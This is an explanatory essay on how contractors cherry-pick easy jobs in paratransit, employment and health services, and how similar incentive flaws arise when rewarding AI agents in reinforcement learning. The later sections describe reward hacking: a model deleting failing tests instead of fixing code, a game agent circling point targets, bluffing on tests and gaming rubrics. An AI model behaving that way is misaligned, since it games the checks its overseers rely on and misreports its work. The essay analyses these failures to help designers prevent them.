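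In employment services, the usual safeguard against parking is a minimum service for every client, such as a meeting once a fortnight. At £25 a meeting, that comes to £650 a year. Ben, the client with untreated depression, might benefit more from £650 of treatment, but the contractor would meet its obligation by seeing him 26 times. The Department for Work and Pensions review found that opinions differ on how much service a contract should specify. The side effects it lists for adding minimum requirements include higher costs for the buyer and weaker incentives for contractors.

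### Taking the choice out of the contractor's hands

Transit agencies generally forbid a broker or call-centre manager that assigns work to run its own vans, according to the National Academies, so it has no reason to keep the easy jobs for itself. A central scheduler can also move work from a carrier that performs poorly to a better one during the contract, so carriers keep competing after they have won their bids.

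The agency has to pay for the call centre and for somebody to monitor it, and its own employees usually cost more than a contractor's. Passengers who ring to ask where their van is may reach a call-taker who can't see the dispatcher's information. If the agency judges the call centre by trips per hour, even a dispatcher with no vans has a reason to favour short trips, because long ones lower that figure.

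*Zones* make one contractor responsible for everybody in an area. They keep vans close to their base and tend to shorten trips, but passengers who cross a boundary may have to change vans, and a delay by one contractor then delays the other. Some zones are harder to serve than others, so a buyer can combine a sprawling zone and a compact one in a single contract to prevent bids for the compact one alone, but larger contracts tend to shut out small local firms. A buyer can instead offer percentages of the whole city's work, such as 50%, 30% and 20%, with a central scheduler dividing up the trips.

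A buyer can also pay for jobs in bundles. In the three-job example, a bundle of five short trips, two long ones and three with wheelchair boarding costs the contractor about $275. If the buyer pays $300 for all ten trips and nothing if any are missed, a contractor who skips a long trip saves $54.40 but loses $300. The contractor would also lose the $300 if a breakdown caused a missed trip, so bidders would charge more to cover that risk. Deducting $60 for each missing long trip would be enough to deter skipping, and would work much like a separate price for long trips.

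Some buyers keep a *provider of last resort*, such as a taxi firm, for jobs that the main contractor can't manage. If the buyer pays for these jobs, the main contractor may pass on every job it dislikes, as with taxis in paratransit. Charging the contractor for the jobs it passes on can prevent this. Suppose the taxi firm asks $70 for the long trip, and the contractor has to pay the $40 difference between that price and its own $30 fee. The contractor then loses less by carrying the passenger itself, which loses it $24.40.

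Random assignment stops contractors from choosing their jobs, and nobody has to judge which jobs are hard, but it ignores which contractor suits which job. It may send a passenger in the north of the city to a firm whose vans are in the south. New York's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, hires private health plans and has randomly assigned people who didn't choose one. In *What Does a Provider Network Do?*, Wallace identifies a way of matching these people to plans that would have reduced spending without making them less satisfied.

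Random assignment also doesn't affect how a contractor treats people once it has them. The Work Programme assigned clients to its main contractors at random, and its evaluators still found parking, where contractors give little help to the clients who are hardest to place in work.

### Trips served and trips requested

Suppose a paratransit contractor receives 1,000 trip requests in a month. If it accepted them all, it would serve 95% of the 800 easy ones and 75% of the 200 hard ones on time. The table shows how its record changes if it refuses some of the hard ones.

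| Contractor's choice | Trips on time | Share of trips served | Share of trips requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves everybody | 910 | 91% | 91% |
| Refuses half the hard requests | 835 | 93% | 84% |
| Refuses all the hard requests | 760 | 95% | 76% |

If the buyer divides on-time trips by trips served, refusing 200 people raises the contractor's punctuality from 91% to 95%, and a bonus paid at 93% would reward the refusals. If the buyer divides by trips requested instead, accepting a hard trip can only help the contractor's score, because the trip has a 75% chance of being on time and a refused trip never counts as on time.

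Even when the score is on-time arrivals divided by requests, a contractor with too few vans can score best by neglecting hard requests. If a van can make three easy trips in the time it takes to make one hard one, the easy trips add an average of 2.85 on-time arrivals and the hard one adds 0.75. Once a van is too late to count as punctual, sending it also does nothing for the score. The buyer therefore needs separate on-time rates for easy and hard requests, and a separate count of vans that never came.

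### A checking procedure

A buyer can look for cherry-picking in five steps.

1. Log every request before anyone can decline it. The buyer's own phone line or website should number each request and record the time the client asked for. The log should distinguish denied trips from missed ones. In the federal definitions in *Counting trip denials and missed trips*, a provider denies a trip by declining to schedule it. It misses a trip if it schedules one but the vehicle never arrives, or arrives outside the pick-up window and the passenger doesn't travel. The log should also keep the time the contractor promised and any later changes, or a dispatcher could make a late van look punctual by moving the appointment.

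2. Record difficulty from facts the contractor doesn't control. For a trip, these include the distance on a map, the district, the hour and whether the passenger registered as a wheelchair user. For a job seeker, the benefit office knows how long the person has been out of work. A contractor that supplies its own ratings may inflate them, as with diagnoses in Medicare.

3. Compare acceptance, waiting time and effort by difficulty. Effort might mean an adviser's hours with a client, or how much longer a ride takes than a direct drive. If a contractor accepts 99% of both easy and hard requests but keeps the hard ones waiting twice as long, the acceptance rate alone would miss the problem. The *2021-2023 ADA Paratransit Triennial Review* of Pace's service around Chicago checks punctuality, denials, trip lengths and waiting lists separately.

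4. Compare contractors on the same mix of work. The buyer calculates each contractor's results for easy and hard requests, then applies them to one standard mix.

5. Follow up the cases that ended without service. The buyer's staff should phone a random sample of these clients to ask what happened and whether anyone else helped them. Cancellations and no-shows matter as much as denials. Federal guidance quoted by DREDF, an American disability rights organisation, says that a passenger who gives up on a very late van and takes a taxi is not at fault for missing the trip, but a contractor's records might still list her as a no-show. If 4% of easy bookings and 15% of hard ones end in a cancellation or no-show, the buyer should find out why.

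The fourth step can reverse a ranking. In this invented comparison, Southside is better than Northside at both kinds of trip but has a worse overall record, because half its requests are hard.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests served on time | 94% | 96% |
| Hard requests served on time | 70% | 78% |
| Hard requests as a share of all requests | 10% | 50% |
| Overall on-time rate | 91.6% | 87% |
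| Rate if 20% of requests were hard | 89.2% | 92.4% |

Someone other than the contractor should check part of the log. *The Current State of Transportation* recommends spot checks of arrival times at known destinations, because contractors' own reports aren't enough. The log may also miss some refusals, since a clerk who talks a caller out of a trip may never record a denial. When reviewers examined San Diego's service for the Federal Transit Administration's *Metropolitan Transit System (MTS)* report, they went through the recorded denials and also watched how staff handled trip requests.

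### Random assignment as a test

Comparing contractors on the same mix of cases corrects only for recorded difficulties. Two passengers may live equally far away, but one lives up a steep track that isn't in any database. If the buyer assigns cases at random, each contractor gets a similar share of such passengers, so a lasting difference in results must come from what the contractors do.

The buyer has to compare results across all the requests originally assigned to each contractor. Suppose two equally skilled contractors each receive 500 of the 1,000 requests at random, and one later drops all its hard cases. That contractor scores 95% on the trips it served, compared with 91% for the other, but only 76% on all the requests it was assigned.

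Anderson and Heaton (2012) used this method in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* to evaluate defence lawyers in Philadelphia. Since April 1993, a court clerk with a log book had sent every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a non-profit whose salaried lawyers work in teams with investigators. Judges appointed private lawyers for the others. For most of the period studied, those lawyers received a flat preparation fee of $1,333 if the case ended before trial or $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. They earned nothing for extra preparation, but five full days of trial could earn them as much as the whole preparation fee.

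The study covered 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The two groups had similar ages, neighbourhoods and criminal records when the clerk assigned them, but many defendants later changed lawyers. Some hired their own, and the Defender Association had to give up cases in which it had a conflict of interest, such as having represented a witness, and received other cases as replacements. By the formal arraignment, an early court hearing, only 59.2% of the defendants assigned to public defenders still had one, while 15.5% of the others now had one.

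Anderson and Heaton dealt with the switching by grouping defendants according to where the clerk's log showed they were first sent. Among those first sent to public defenders, 19.5% received life sentences, compared with 26.2% of the others, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. But those defendants were only 43.7 points more likely than the others to have a public defender. Dividing 6.7 by 0.437 gives an estimated reduction of about 15 points for a defendant who had one. After adjusting for small differences between the groups, Anderson and Heaton estimated the reduction at 16 points, or 62% of the chance of a life sentence.

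They also estimate that public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19% and expected time in prison by 24%. The result for murder convictions is weaker than the one for life sentences. Without the adjustments, the estimated effect is half as large and could be due to chance.

A conventional analysis of the same records compared defendants by the lawyer they ended up with and adjusted for recorded traits. It found no effect on murder convictions and less than a third of the effect on life sentences. The defendants who kept their public defenders were not a random selection, and the adjustments couldn't fully correct for that.

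Random assignment means that differences in the lawyers' mix of cases don't explain the results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the flat fee. Public defenders also had colleagues, investigators and money for expert witnesses, and didn't depend on judges for their next case. Their clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty to at least some charges, but no more likely to be found guilty of any charge. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders negotiated pleas to lesser charges in cases that private lawyers took to trial. Private lawyers also earned more when a case went to trial. Anderson had worked for the Defender Association, in a different unit.

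*What Difference Does a Health Plan Make?* (Geruso, Layton and Wallace, 2020) applied the same test to ten Medicaid plans in New York City. Each month, an official went through a list of people who hadn't chosen a plan and assigned each batch of about 20 to the next plan on a rota. The study followed 65,591 adults assigned between 2008 and 2012, who spent more than 90% of the next six months in their assigned plans.

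A person in the lowest-spending plan used about 30% less care, measured by its cost, than the same person would have used in the highest-spending plan. The published version, Geruso, Layton and Wallace (2023), puts the difference at at least 25%. Plans paid similar prices for the same treatment, so the savings came from providing less care. Members of low-spending plans received less of some recommended care, including cervical cancer screening, and were more likely to go into hospital with conditions that good care can often control.

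Among people who chose their own plans, risk-adjusted comparisons exaggerated the differences in spending between plans, even after allowing for each person's earlier medical costs. Sicker people tended to choose the plans that provided more care. The order of the plans stayed much the same, so a buyer could use risk-adjusted figures to rank them. But a buyer that based bonuses on the size of the differences might be rewarding selection.

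The low-spending plans' effect on spending was 60% larger for people who had used medical care before joining than for those who hadn't. This resembles parking, but it may not have been deliberate. Wallace finds that plans with fewer doctors reduce spending by making care harder to get, which cuts both needed and unneeded treatment. The added difficulty affects people who need a doctor far more than people who don't.

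Researchers can also use random assignment to compare public and private provision, which the employment studies couldn't do cleanly. *The Private Provision of Public Services*, a working paper on nearly 100,000 Medicaid members, found that private plans spent nearly 10% less than a state-run system. According to ReachMD, a medical news outlet, the later journal version puts the saving at 5.6% and reports that quality and satisfaction fell when private plans managed medical benefits.

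A buyer doesn't need to randomise all its work. It could assign one suitable request in five at random and let a dispatcher match the rest to the nearest van. The contractors shouldn't know which requests are part of the test, or they could take special care with those.

### Requests that nobody makes

A log can't include a request that a client never makes. In the punctuality example, the contractor that refused every hard request got only 760 of 1,000 passengers to their destinations on time. If half the people with hard trips stop asking, the buyer's log shows 900 requests and the contractor's score rises to 84%. When they have all stopped, the log shows 800 requests, no refusals and a score of 95%, although the contractor carries no more passengers than before.

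A 2001 federal assessment in Miami found that 19% of callers to the paratransit booking line hung up before anyone answered or finished taking their booking. On one sample day, nearly all of those who gave up had waited more than five minutes. For several years, Los Angeles made passengers phone two hours before their return trip to reconfirm it, which some couldn't do because they were on dialysis or taking an exam. *The Current State of Transportation*, which describes both cases, adds that demand often rises when agencies remove such obstacles. Some of the new passengers had presumably wanted to travel before.

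A buyer can look for missing requests by comparing the number of requests with the number of eligible people in each district. If wheelchair users in one district book half as many trips per person as those in similar districts, the buyer should ask some of them why. It can also count abandoned calls and interview registered clients who have stopped booking. If bookings for hard trips jump after a new contractor takes over, the old one may have been discouraging them, although the new one may have advertised more. DREDF's guide to punctuality (2010) has a section for agencies whose data meet every goal but whose riders are still very unhappy.

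### False alarms

A contractor can do badly on hard jobs without avoiding them. A firm with only three vans that take wheelchairs may be unable to serve a fourth wheelchair user at 8 in the morning, and a firm with its garage on the east side will arrive later for trips in the west. Hard trips may also run late because many of them fall in the rush hour. Some paratransit operators have enough spare drivers to cover holidays but not sudden illness, so when a driver is sick, dispatchers add that driver's trips to other vans, which then run late. A provider of last resort will have the worst record, because the buyer sends it the jobs that others couldn't do.

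To tell these cases from cherry-picking, the buyer can look at times when the contractor had a suitable van free. If the contractor still declined long trips but accepted short ones, a lack of vans can't explain the pattern. The buyer should also check whether the contractor had anything to gain. A firm paid by the hour to drive runs someone else schedules has little reason to avoid long trips. If the buyer raises the payment for long trips and the refusals stop while the fleet stays the same, the old rate was probably the reason for them.

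A gap between contractors can also be due to chance when the numbers are small. If two contractors each receive 200 hard requests and have a 75% chance of serving each one on time, their results could still differ by eight percentage points. The federal guidance in *Capacity Constraints* covers regular or repeated failures and excludes the occasional late, missed or denied trip. A buyer could likewise penalize a gap only if it persists for several months, and ask the contractor to explain it in the meantime.

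A contractor may still be short of capacity by choice, for example if it bought three accessible vans knowing that the work needed six. The passenger waits just as long whether or not the shortage was deliberate. If the contract specifies how many accessible vans must be available at each hour, the buyer can enforce that number without proving why the contractor turned anyone down.

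## Setting rewards for automated agents

A company that trains an automated agent has much the same problem as a public buyer. It has to score each piece of work, and the scores determine which work the agent learns to do. The *designer*, the person who sets the scores, can make the same mistake as a buyer who pays $30 for every trip.

Most of this training uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task and a reward function scores the attempt. The score may come from a program, such as a test that checks whether code runs, or from a second model that judges the attempt. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make its behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely and its behavior in low-scoring attempts less likely.

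Suppose a model sometimes repairs a faulty program and sometimes just deletes the test that the program failed. If the reward function gives a point whenever no test fails, training makes both behaviours more common, and it favours deletion if deletion earns the point more often.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't say what should happen in every situation. Most contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook some situations and don't have time to program for others, and nobody knows how to turn some goals into a score. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose and fill it when they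 know more, as businesses do when they expect to renegotiate a contract.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on measured and unmeasured tasks. The instruction "get coffee" involves two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. The designer of a self-driving car can reward speed reliably, but has more trouble rewarding courtesy to other drivers. The designer may therefore do best to reward speed weakly or not at all.

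The idea of selling the firm to the agent has also been applied to automated agents. An owner who can't write a complete contract can sell the business to its manager, who then bears all the consequences of running it. The equivalent for an automated agent is a reward that reflects the wider results of its work. A system that labels photographs could be rewarded for keeping users and avoiding bad publicity as well as for accurate labels. When Google's system labelled Black people as gorillas, the error did far more damage than its effect on the accuracy rate would suggest. But a single label hardly affects how many users stay, so a reward based on such results would give the system very little guidance about any one photograph.

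Outside rules and customs help people deal with gaps in a contract, but a reward function doesn't provide that help. A worker paid by the box will walk around a vase in her way because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. A robot that earns points for boxes and loses none for breaking vases will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need agents that can consult outside rules and customs, as the worker does. They argue by analogy and report no experiments.

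### When the score leaves something out

Wang and Huang state the comparison as a theorem. For their main result, they assume that the quality of a piece of work has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that the agent has limited resources, such as computing time, to divide among the dimensions. They conclude that the agent will put too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation misses, and that the designer will get less than the same resources could have produced.

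In one model, the agent's behaviour depends partly on the score and partly on the designer's real aims, to the extent that training has instilled them. In an invented example, an agent writes reports for a designer who values accuracy and clarity equally but scores only accuracy. Each quality rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, so an equal split of effort is best. If the score accounts for half of what drives the agent, 80% of its effort goes into accuracy and the report loses 5% of its possible value. If the score accounts for nine-tenths, 99% of the effort goes into accuracy and the loss is 23%.

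Wang and Huang's result fails for some evaluations that report fewer numbers than there are qualities, although they present it as holding for all of them. If the designer reports one number, accuracy plus clarity, the evaluation meets their assumption as worded. But the agent earns the most by dividing its effort equally between the two, and the report loses nothing. Their proof misses this case because it treats an evaluation as scoring some qualities separately and ignoring the rest.

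They discuss a similar objection, that one judge could grade the whole piece of work, and reply that a single number can steer the agent in only one direction. That is enough if the direction is right. Their warning still applies in practice, because nobody has a score that adds up everything that matters with the right weights. But a designer should worry much more about what the score ignores or weights wrongly than about how many parts it has.

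A second result concerns agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a database. Each tool can fail alone, and each pair of tools can fail in combination. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. With five checks per tool, a designer can cover 91% of the 55 but only 10% of the 5,050. However, this counts every pair equally, and many pairs may hardly matter. A single test of the finished work can also catch many bad combinations at once.

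The paper contains no experiments, but it suggests giving the same AI model more tools to see whether the unscored qualities get worse. It also suggests that designers check, before releasing an agent, whether the score weights each quality as they would. If human raters can't tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but wrong one, the score gives too much weight to pleasing people, and the paper predicts that training will produce flattery.

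### An agent that earns no wage

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) studies automated agents owned by different companies, which therefore have their own costs and interests, as contractors do. In a simplified version of one of its examples, an agent can take a careful action, which costs it 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, or a careless one, which costs nothing and succeeds 10% of the time. Each success is worth about 1.56 to the buyer. The buyer must pay at least 1 per success to make the careful action worthwhile for the agent. Paying 1 leaves the buyer with 0.5 on average, compared with 0.16 if it pays nothing. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the agent rejects a contract because it expects, perhaps wrongly, to lose by it.

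A model in training isn't paid and can't quit. It has no cost of 0.8 to recover, so any reward for success, even 0.01, tends to make the careful action more common. The designer can give out points for free and doesn't have to compensate the model for risk. Training also works whether or not the model wants points. The algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, much as a gardener who sows seed only from the tallest plants gets taller plants.

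Limited time or computing power partly takes the place of a contractor's costs, because work on one task displaces work on another, as with van hours. Earlier training also partly fills this role. A model usually starts reinforcement learning with strong tendencies from that training, and many designers penalise it for moving far from them so that it continues to write fluently.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, show that the best reward depends on what the model already tends to do. In their example, a model initially gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses those values as rewards, the model still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time. If the designer exaggerates the difference by setting the rewards at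 0 and 3, that share falls to 31%.

In their analysis, the best reward gives the maximum to every answer above a quality threshold and nothing to every answer below it. Zuo's argument for simple contracts favoured linear payment, but it assumed a buyer who knows little about how results will vary, whereas this designer can calculate how the model will respond. Wang and colleagues tested a version of the idea on methods that steer a trained model as it writes. On average, GPT-4 judged the results as good as or better than those of each rival method more than 66% of the time. That figure includes ties, so the share of outright wins is lower.

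### Choosing the easy task

An agent can favour easy tasks only if it has some say in what it does next. For example, a coding agent might pick from a list of reported faults. Suppose each finished task earns one point and the agent works for an hour. It can expect 11.4 points from 5-minute tasks that succeed 95% of the time, but only 0.5 points from a 60-minute task that succeeds half the time. The long task would have to be worth 22.8 points to match the short ones.

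Paying by expected time works for van trips, but here a failed task earns nothing. At one point per expected minute, the agent averages 0.95 points a minute on short tasks and only 0.5 on long ones. To equalize the rates, the designer has to divide each task's expected time by its chance of success, which gives 5.3 points for the short task and 120 for the long one.

The right reward also changes as the agent learns. If its success rate on long tasks rises to 80%, a reward of 22.8 points earns it 0.30 points a minute, and training now favours long tasks over short ones. The two would now earn the same rate if the reward were 14.25 points. Very high rewards are also risky. If the agent almost never completes a task honestly, this formula sets an enormous reward for it, and one way of cheating on the task could earn more points than hours of ordinary work.

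These figures show what a reward function encourages, but they don't show how often agents take the easy option. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a real case in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

A designer can remedy cherry-picking more easily than most buyers can, because the designer decides which tasks a model attempts during training and how many times.

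### Answering or staying silent

Even if the designer assigns every question, a model may be able to avoid one by responding "I don't know". Its *coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and its *accuracy* is the share of its answers that are right. By declining hard questions, it can raise its accuracy while lowering its coverage, as a paratransit contractor can improve its punctuality by refusing hard trips.

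In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model has a 95% chance of answering each of the 60 easy questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of the 40 hard ones. The table shows its expected score if it answers every question and if it answers only the easy ones.

| Scoring rule | Answers all 100 | Answers only the easy 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per right answer | 69 | 57 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 95% |
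| 1 if right, −⅓ if wrong, 0 if silent | 58.7 | 56 |
| 1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 if silent | 38 | 54 |
| 1 if right, −9 if wrong, 0 if silent | −210 | 30 |

The first rule rewards guessing, while the second rewards leaving questions unanswered. Under the second, a model could do even better by answering only the question it was surest of. The last three rules let the designer decide how sure the model should be before it answers.

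In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that ordinary tests encourage language models to bluff. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score an answer with invented facts above "I don't know".

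They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and scoring it 1 for a right answer, 0 for silence and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, an answer earns on average

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 when *t* is 0.5, 3 when *t* is 0.75 (although the paper gives 2), and 9 when *t* is 0.9. The instructions to the model have to state *t*, because whether a guess is worthwhile depends on the penalty.

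The designer of a scoring rule has to decide how to score cheating as well as silence. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 62.5% if the designer discards them and 70% if they count as successes.

A designer can also ask the model to state its confidence and let the user decide whether to rely on the answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for this by averaging a rescaled version of the threshold rule over all values of *t*. A model that states confidence *c* earns 2*c* − *c*² if it is right and −*c*² if it is wrong. If it has a 70% chance of being right, it earns 0.49 on average by stating 0.7 and 0.40 by stating 1.

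### Whether models can learn the threshold

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training a single model to follow whatever threshold the user sets. An earlier attempt had failed because the model made about as many errors at one threshold as at another. The paper attributes this failure to the training algorithm.

Many developers use an algorithm called *GRPO*, which has the model attempt each task several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts at a question are wrong and half decline to answer. With *t* at 0.5, the wrong answers earn −1 and the others earn 0, which the algorithm converts to −1 and +1. With *t* at 0.9, the wrong answers earn −9, but the converted values are still −1 and +1, so the larger penalty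 doesn't change what the model learns from that group.

He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, so that the largest penalties didn't outweigh everything else. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that the smaller of their two models declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy rose from about 68% to 81%, on average across eight tests. When they put the division back, the model again behaved almost the same at every threshold, which is good evidence that the division was the cause.

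The model still fell short of the highest target, reaching 81% rather than 90%. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below target across all the thresholds, and it got fewer than 5% right when it had to answer every question. On a set of simpler maths problems, it met every target. Rewarding a model for abstaining when appropriate evidently works better for some kinds of question than for others. The results are also limited to two models from one family, Qwen3.

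A model that always declines a certain kind of question gets a reward of 0 every time, which could also keep it from learning to answer such questions. In this experiment, though, models trained with the penalty were almost as good at answering as models trained without it. It may have helped that He and colleagues set the threshold to zero for 10% of the training examples, so that answering them was never worse than declining.

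### Tasks that teach nothing

The same comparison within groups can keep the model from improving at the hardest tasks, even if it attempts every one. If all the attempts at a task fail, they earn the same reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if they all succeed. For the hardest tasks, the result resembles parking, since the model works on them without getting better at them. It isn't cherry-picking, because the model gains nothing by avoiding them.

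The effect depends on *p*, the chance that each attempt succeeds. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, when groups are large, a task's influence on training is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)) under GRPO and to *p*(1 − *p*) under Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. The table applies these formulas to three tasks and adds the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures.

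| Chance of success | Groups of eight with mixed results | Influence with division | Influence without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 57% | 60 | 36 |
| 1% | 8% | 20 | 4 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives hard and very easy tasks more weight relative to medium ones, but it also makes the size of the penalty for a wrong answer irrelevant. A designer who drops the division so that the model will respond to confidence thresholds reduces the weight of hard tasks and may need to restore that weight in some other way.

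Ignoring the hardest tasks for a while may do no harm. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a natural curriculum, because training concentrates on tasks that the model can sometimes do. As the model improves, it begins to succeed at tasks that it could not do before.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the larger the share of problems on which every attempt failed, the worse the model's relative test performance, with a correlation of −0.86. This doesn't prove that the failed problems held the model back, since a weaker model also fails more problems. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that groups of attempts with identical rewards become more common as training goes on, because the model gets more tasks right on every attempt.

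Mistakes on nearly mastered tasks have a large effect in GRPO. If seven of eight attempts succeed, it gives each success a value of 0.38 and the one failure −2.65. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) warns that such corrections are rare and can make training unstable, especially on hard questions.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several remedies. DAPO detects groups with identical rewards and samples again until it has useful ones. This saves computing time, but if a designer does it by replacing the tasks that always fail, the hardest work drops out of training. MT-GRPO adjusts how much training each task receives and substantially improved results on the worst-performing task. RL-ZVP lets the model learn even when all the rewards are the same, based on how uncertain it was at each step.

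A designer can also run more attempts. If a task succeeds 1% of the time, it takes 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. Breaking the task into steps and rewarding each one requires fewer attempts, but then the designer has to decide how to add up the rewards.

### Adding scores together

The usual blended reward is a weighted sum. Suppose an agent can answer customers in three ways, each scored on accuracy and politeness. The first is always accurate but never polite (1, 0), the second is the reverse (0, 1), and the third is moderately good at both (0.45, 0.45). Under any weights that add up to 1, the third scores 0.45 and at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the third the best.

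A reward equal to the lower of the two scores gives 0, 0 and 0.45, so the balanced approach earns the most. If its scores were (0.55, 0.55), a sum with equal weights would also have ranked it first. A weighted sum fails when moderate scores on both qualities add up to less than a high score on one.

The designer also has to apply the lower-score rule to each answer separately. A model that is accurate but rude half the time, and polite but wrong the other half, averages 0.5 on both qualities. If the rule is applied to these averages, the model beats the balanced approach, even though none of its answers is both accurate and polite.

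Designers meet this problem most often with *rubrics*, checklists that a judge model uses to grade essays, advice and other work that has no single right answer. A hypothetical rubric for medical questions gives 5 points for warning about a dangerous drug interaction and 2 points for each of five easy items, such as clear headings. An answer with all the easy items but no warning scores 10 out of 15, while one with the warning and two easy items scores 9. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies letting points on some criteria make up for failures on others as a cause of reward hacking, and studies an alternative in which a group of criteria earns credit only if all of them are met.

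Strict groups of criteria make success rarer. If an answer has a 60% chance of meeting each of five criteria, independently of the others, it has only an 8% chance of meeting all five. About half of all sets of eight attempts would then contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from those sets. It may therefore be better to reserve strict grouping for a few essential criteria.

Experiments show that blended rewards can help. He and colleagues compared their three-part reward, which covers right answers, wrong answers and silence, with a plain reward for right answers. When their larger model had to answer every question, it got 64% right under either reward. On a combined measure of accuracy and coverage, averaged over all thresholds, it scored 0.261 with the three-part reward and 0.195 with the plain one. But that measure matches the reward used at the end of the model's training,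 so the three-part reward would be expected to score higher. The unchanged 64% is more informative, since it suggests that the extra parts reduced the model's ability little, if at all.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a case in which a blended reward did harm. Strong judge models preferred the trained model to the version from before training when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier version when they judged overall quality without it. A rubric can miss padding, irrelevance and imprecise facts, so a model can gain points on the listed items while getting worse in those respects. Using a more reliable judge during training reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. This comes much closer to testing Wang and Huang's prediction than anything in their own paper, although the evidence consists of other models' opinions of quality.

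A designer therefore has to check both whether the judge misapplies the rubric and whether the rubric leaves something out. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for the first fault by having a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers as the training judge every 20 training steps. It then counts how often the training judge gives credit that the stronger one does not. Two judges that share a rubric will both miss whatever it omits, so the designer also needs some comparisons made without the rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) tries to keep the rubric up to date by revising its criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes.

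### A checklist for the designer

Training experiments or simple arithmetic support the following steps.

1. If the agent can choose its tasks, calculate the points per minute for each kind at its current success rate, and repeat the calculation as it improves. If the rates differ widely, assign the tasks.
2. Decide in advance what a wrong answer, a silent one and a cheating one will earn. Put the confidence threshold in the instructions.
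3. Inspect the rewards after the training algorithm has rescaled them. If a penalty of 9 and a penalty of 1 come out the same, the model can't learn the difference.
4. Report results separately for easy and hard tasks, along with the share of tasks on which every attempt earned the same reward.
5. Use a weighted sum only if strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another. Where every answer needs both, score the weaker one.
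6. Have people or strong judge models regularly compare the new model's work with the old model's, without showing them the rubric.

The remaining steps come mainly from experience and theory about human contracts, so a designer should try them on a small scale first.

7. List the qualities that matter and compare their weights in the score with the weights they deserve.
8. If an important quality has no usable measure, try weakening the rewards that compete with it.
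9. Treat the first reward function as a draft, and set a date to revise it.

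## Paying vendors for work done by AI agents

A shop that wants an automated agent to answer its customers' questions usually hires a software company, the *vendor*, to provide one rather than training its own. The vendor charges per job and also decides how to train and adjust the agent. If it rewards the agent for whatever the shop pays for, a flaw in the payment metric can shape the agent's behaviour without anyone at the vendor intending it.

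### What vendors charge for

Business software companies have traditionally charged for each employee who uses the product. That works badly for agents, because a buyer whose agent does the work of 20 people needs fewer licences. Even so, Mondaq's *Outcome-Based Software Pricing* found that only four of 65 companies charged entirely by outcome in 2026. All four sold customer service or similar work, where outcomes are easy to count. At 53 of the 65, the customer bore the risk that the software wouldn't deliver results.

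Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, offers its Agentforce agents under several payment metrics. The table uses August 2026 prices from Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* and September prices from the website of Fin, an agent made by the software company Intercom.

| Payment metric | Price | What earns the vendor more |
|---|---|---|
| User | Salesforce: $125 a month, with unlimited use by that employee | More licences, and less use of each |
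| Action, such as looking up an order | Salesforce: $0.10 | More steps |
| Conversation | Salesforce: $2 | More conversations, solved or not |
| Resolved case | Salesforce: $2 | More cases that count as resolved |
| Fixed fee plus resolved cases | Fin: $49 a month, including 50 cases, then $0.99 each | More cases that count as resolved, after the first 50 |

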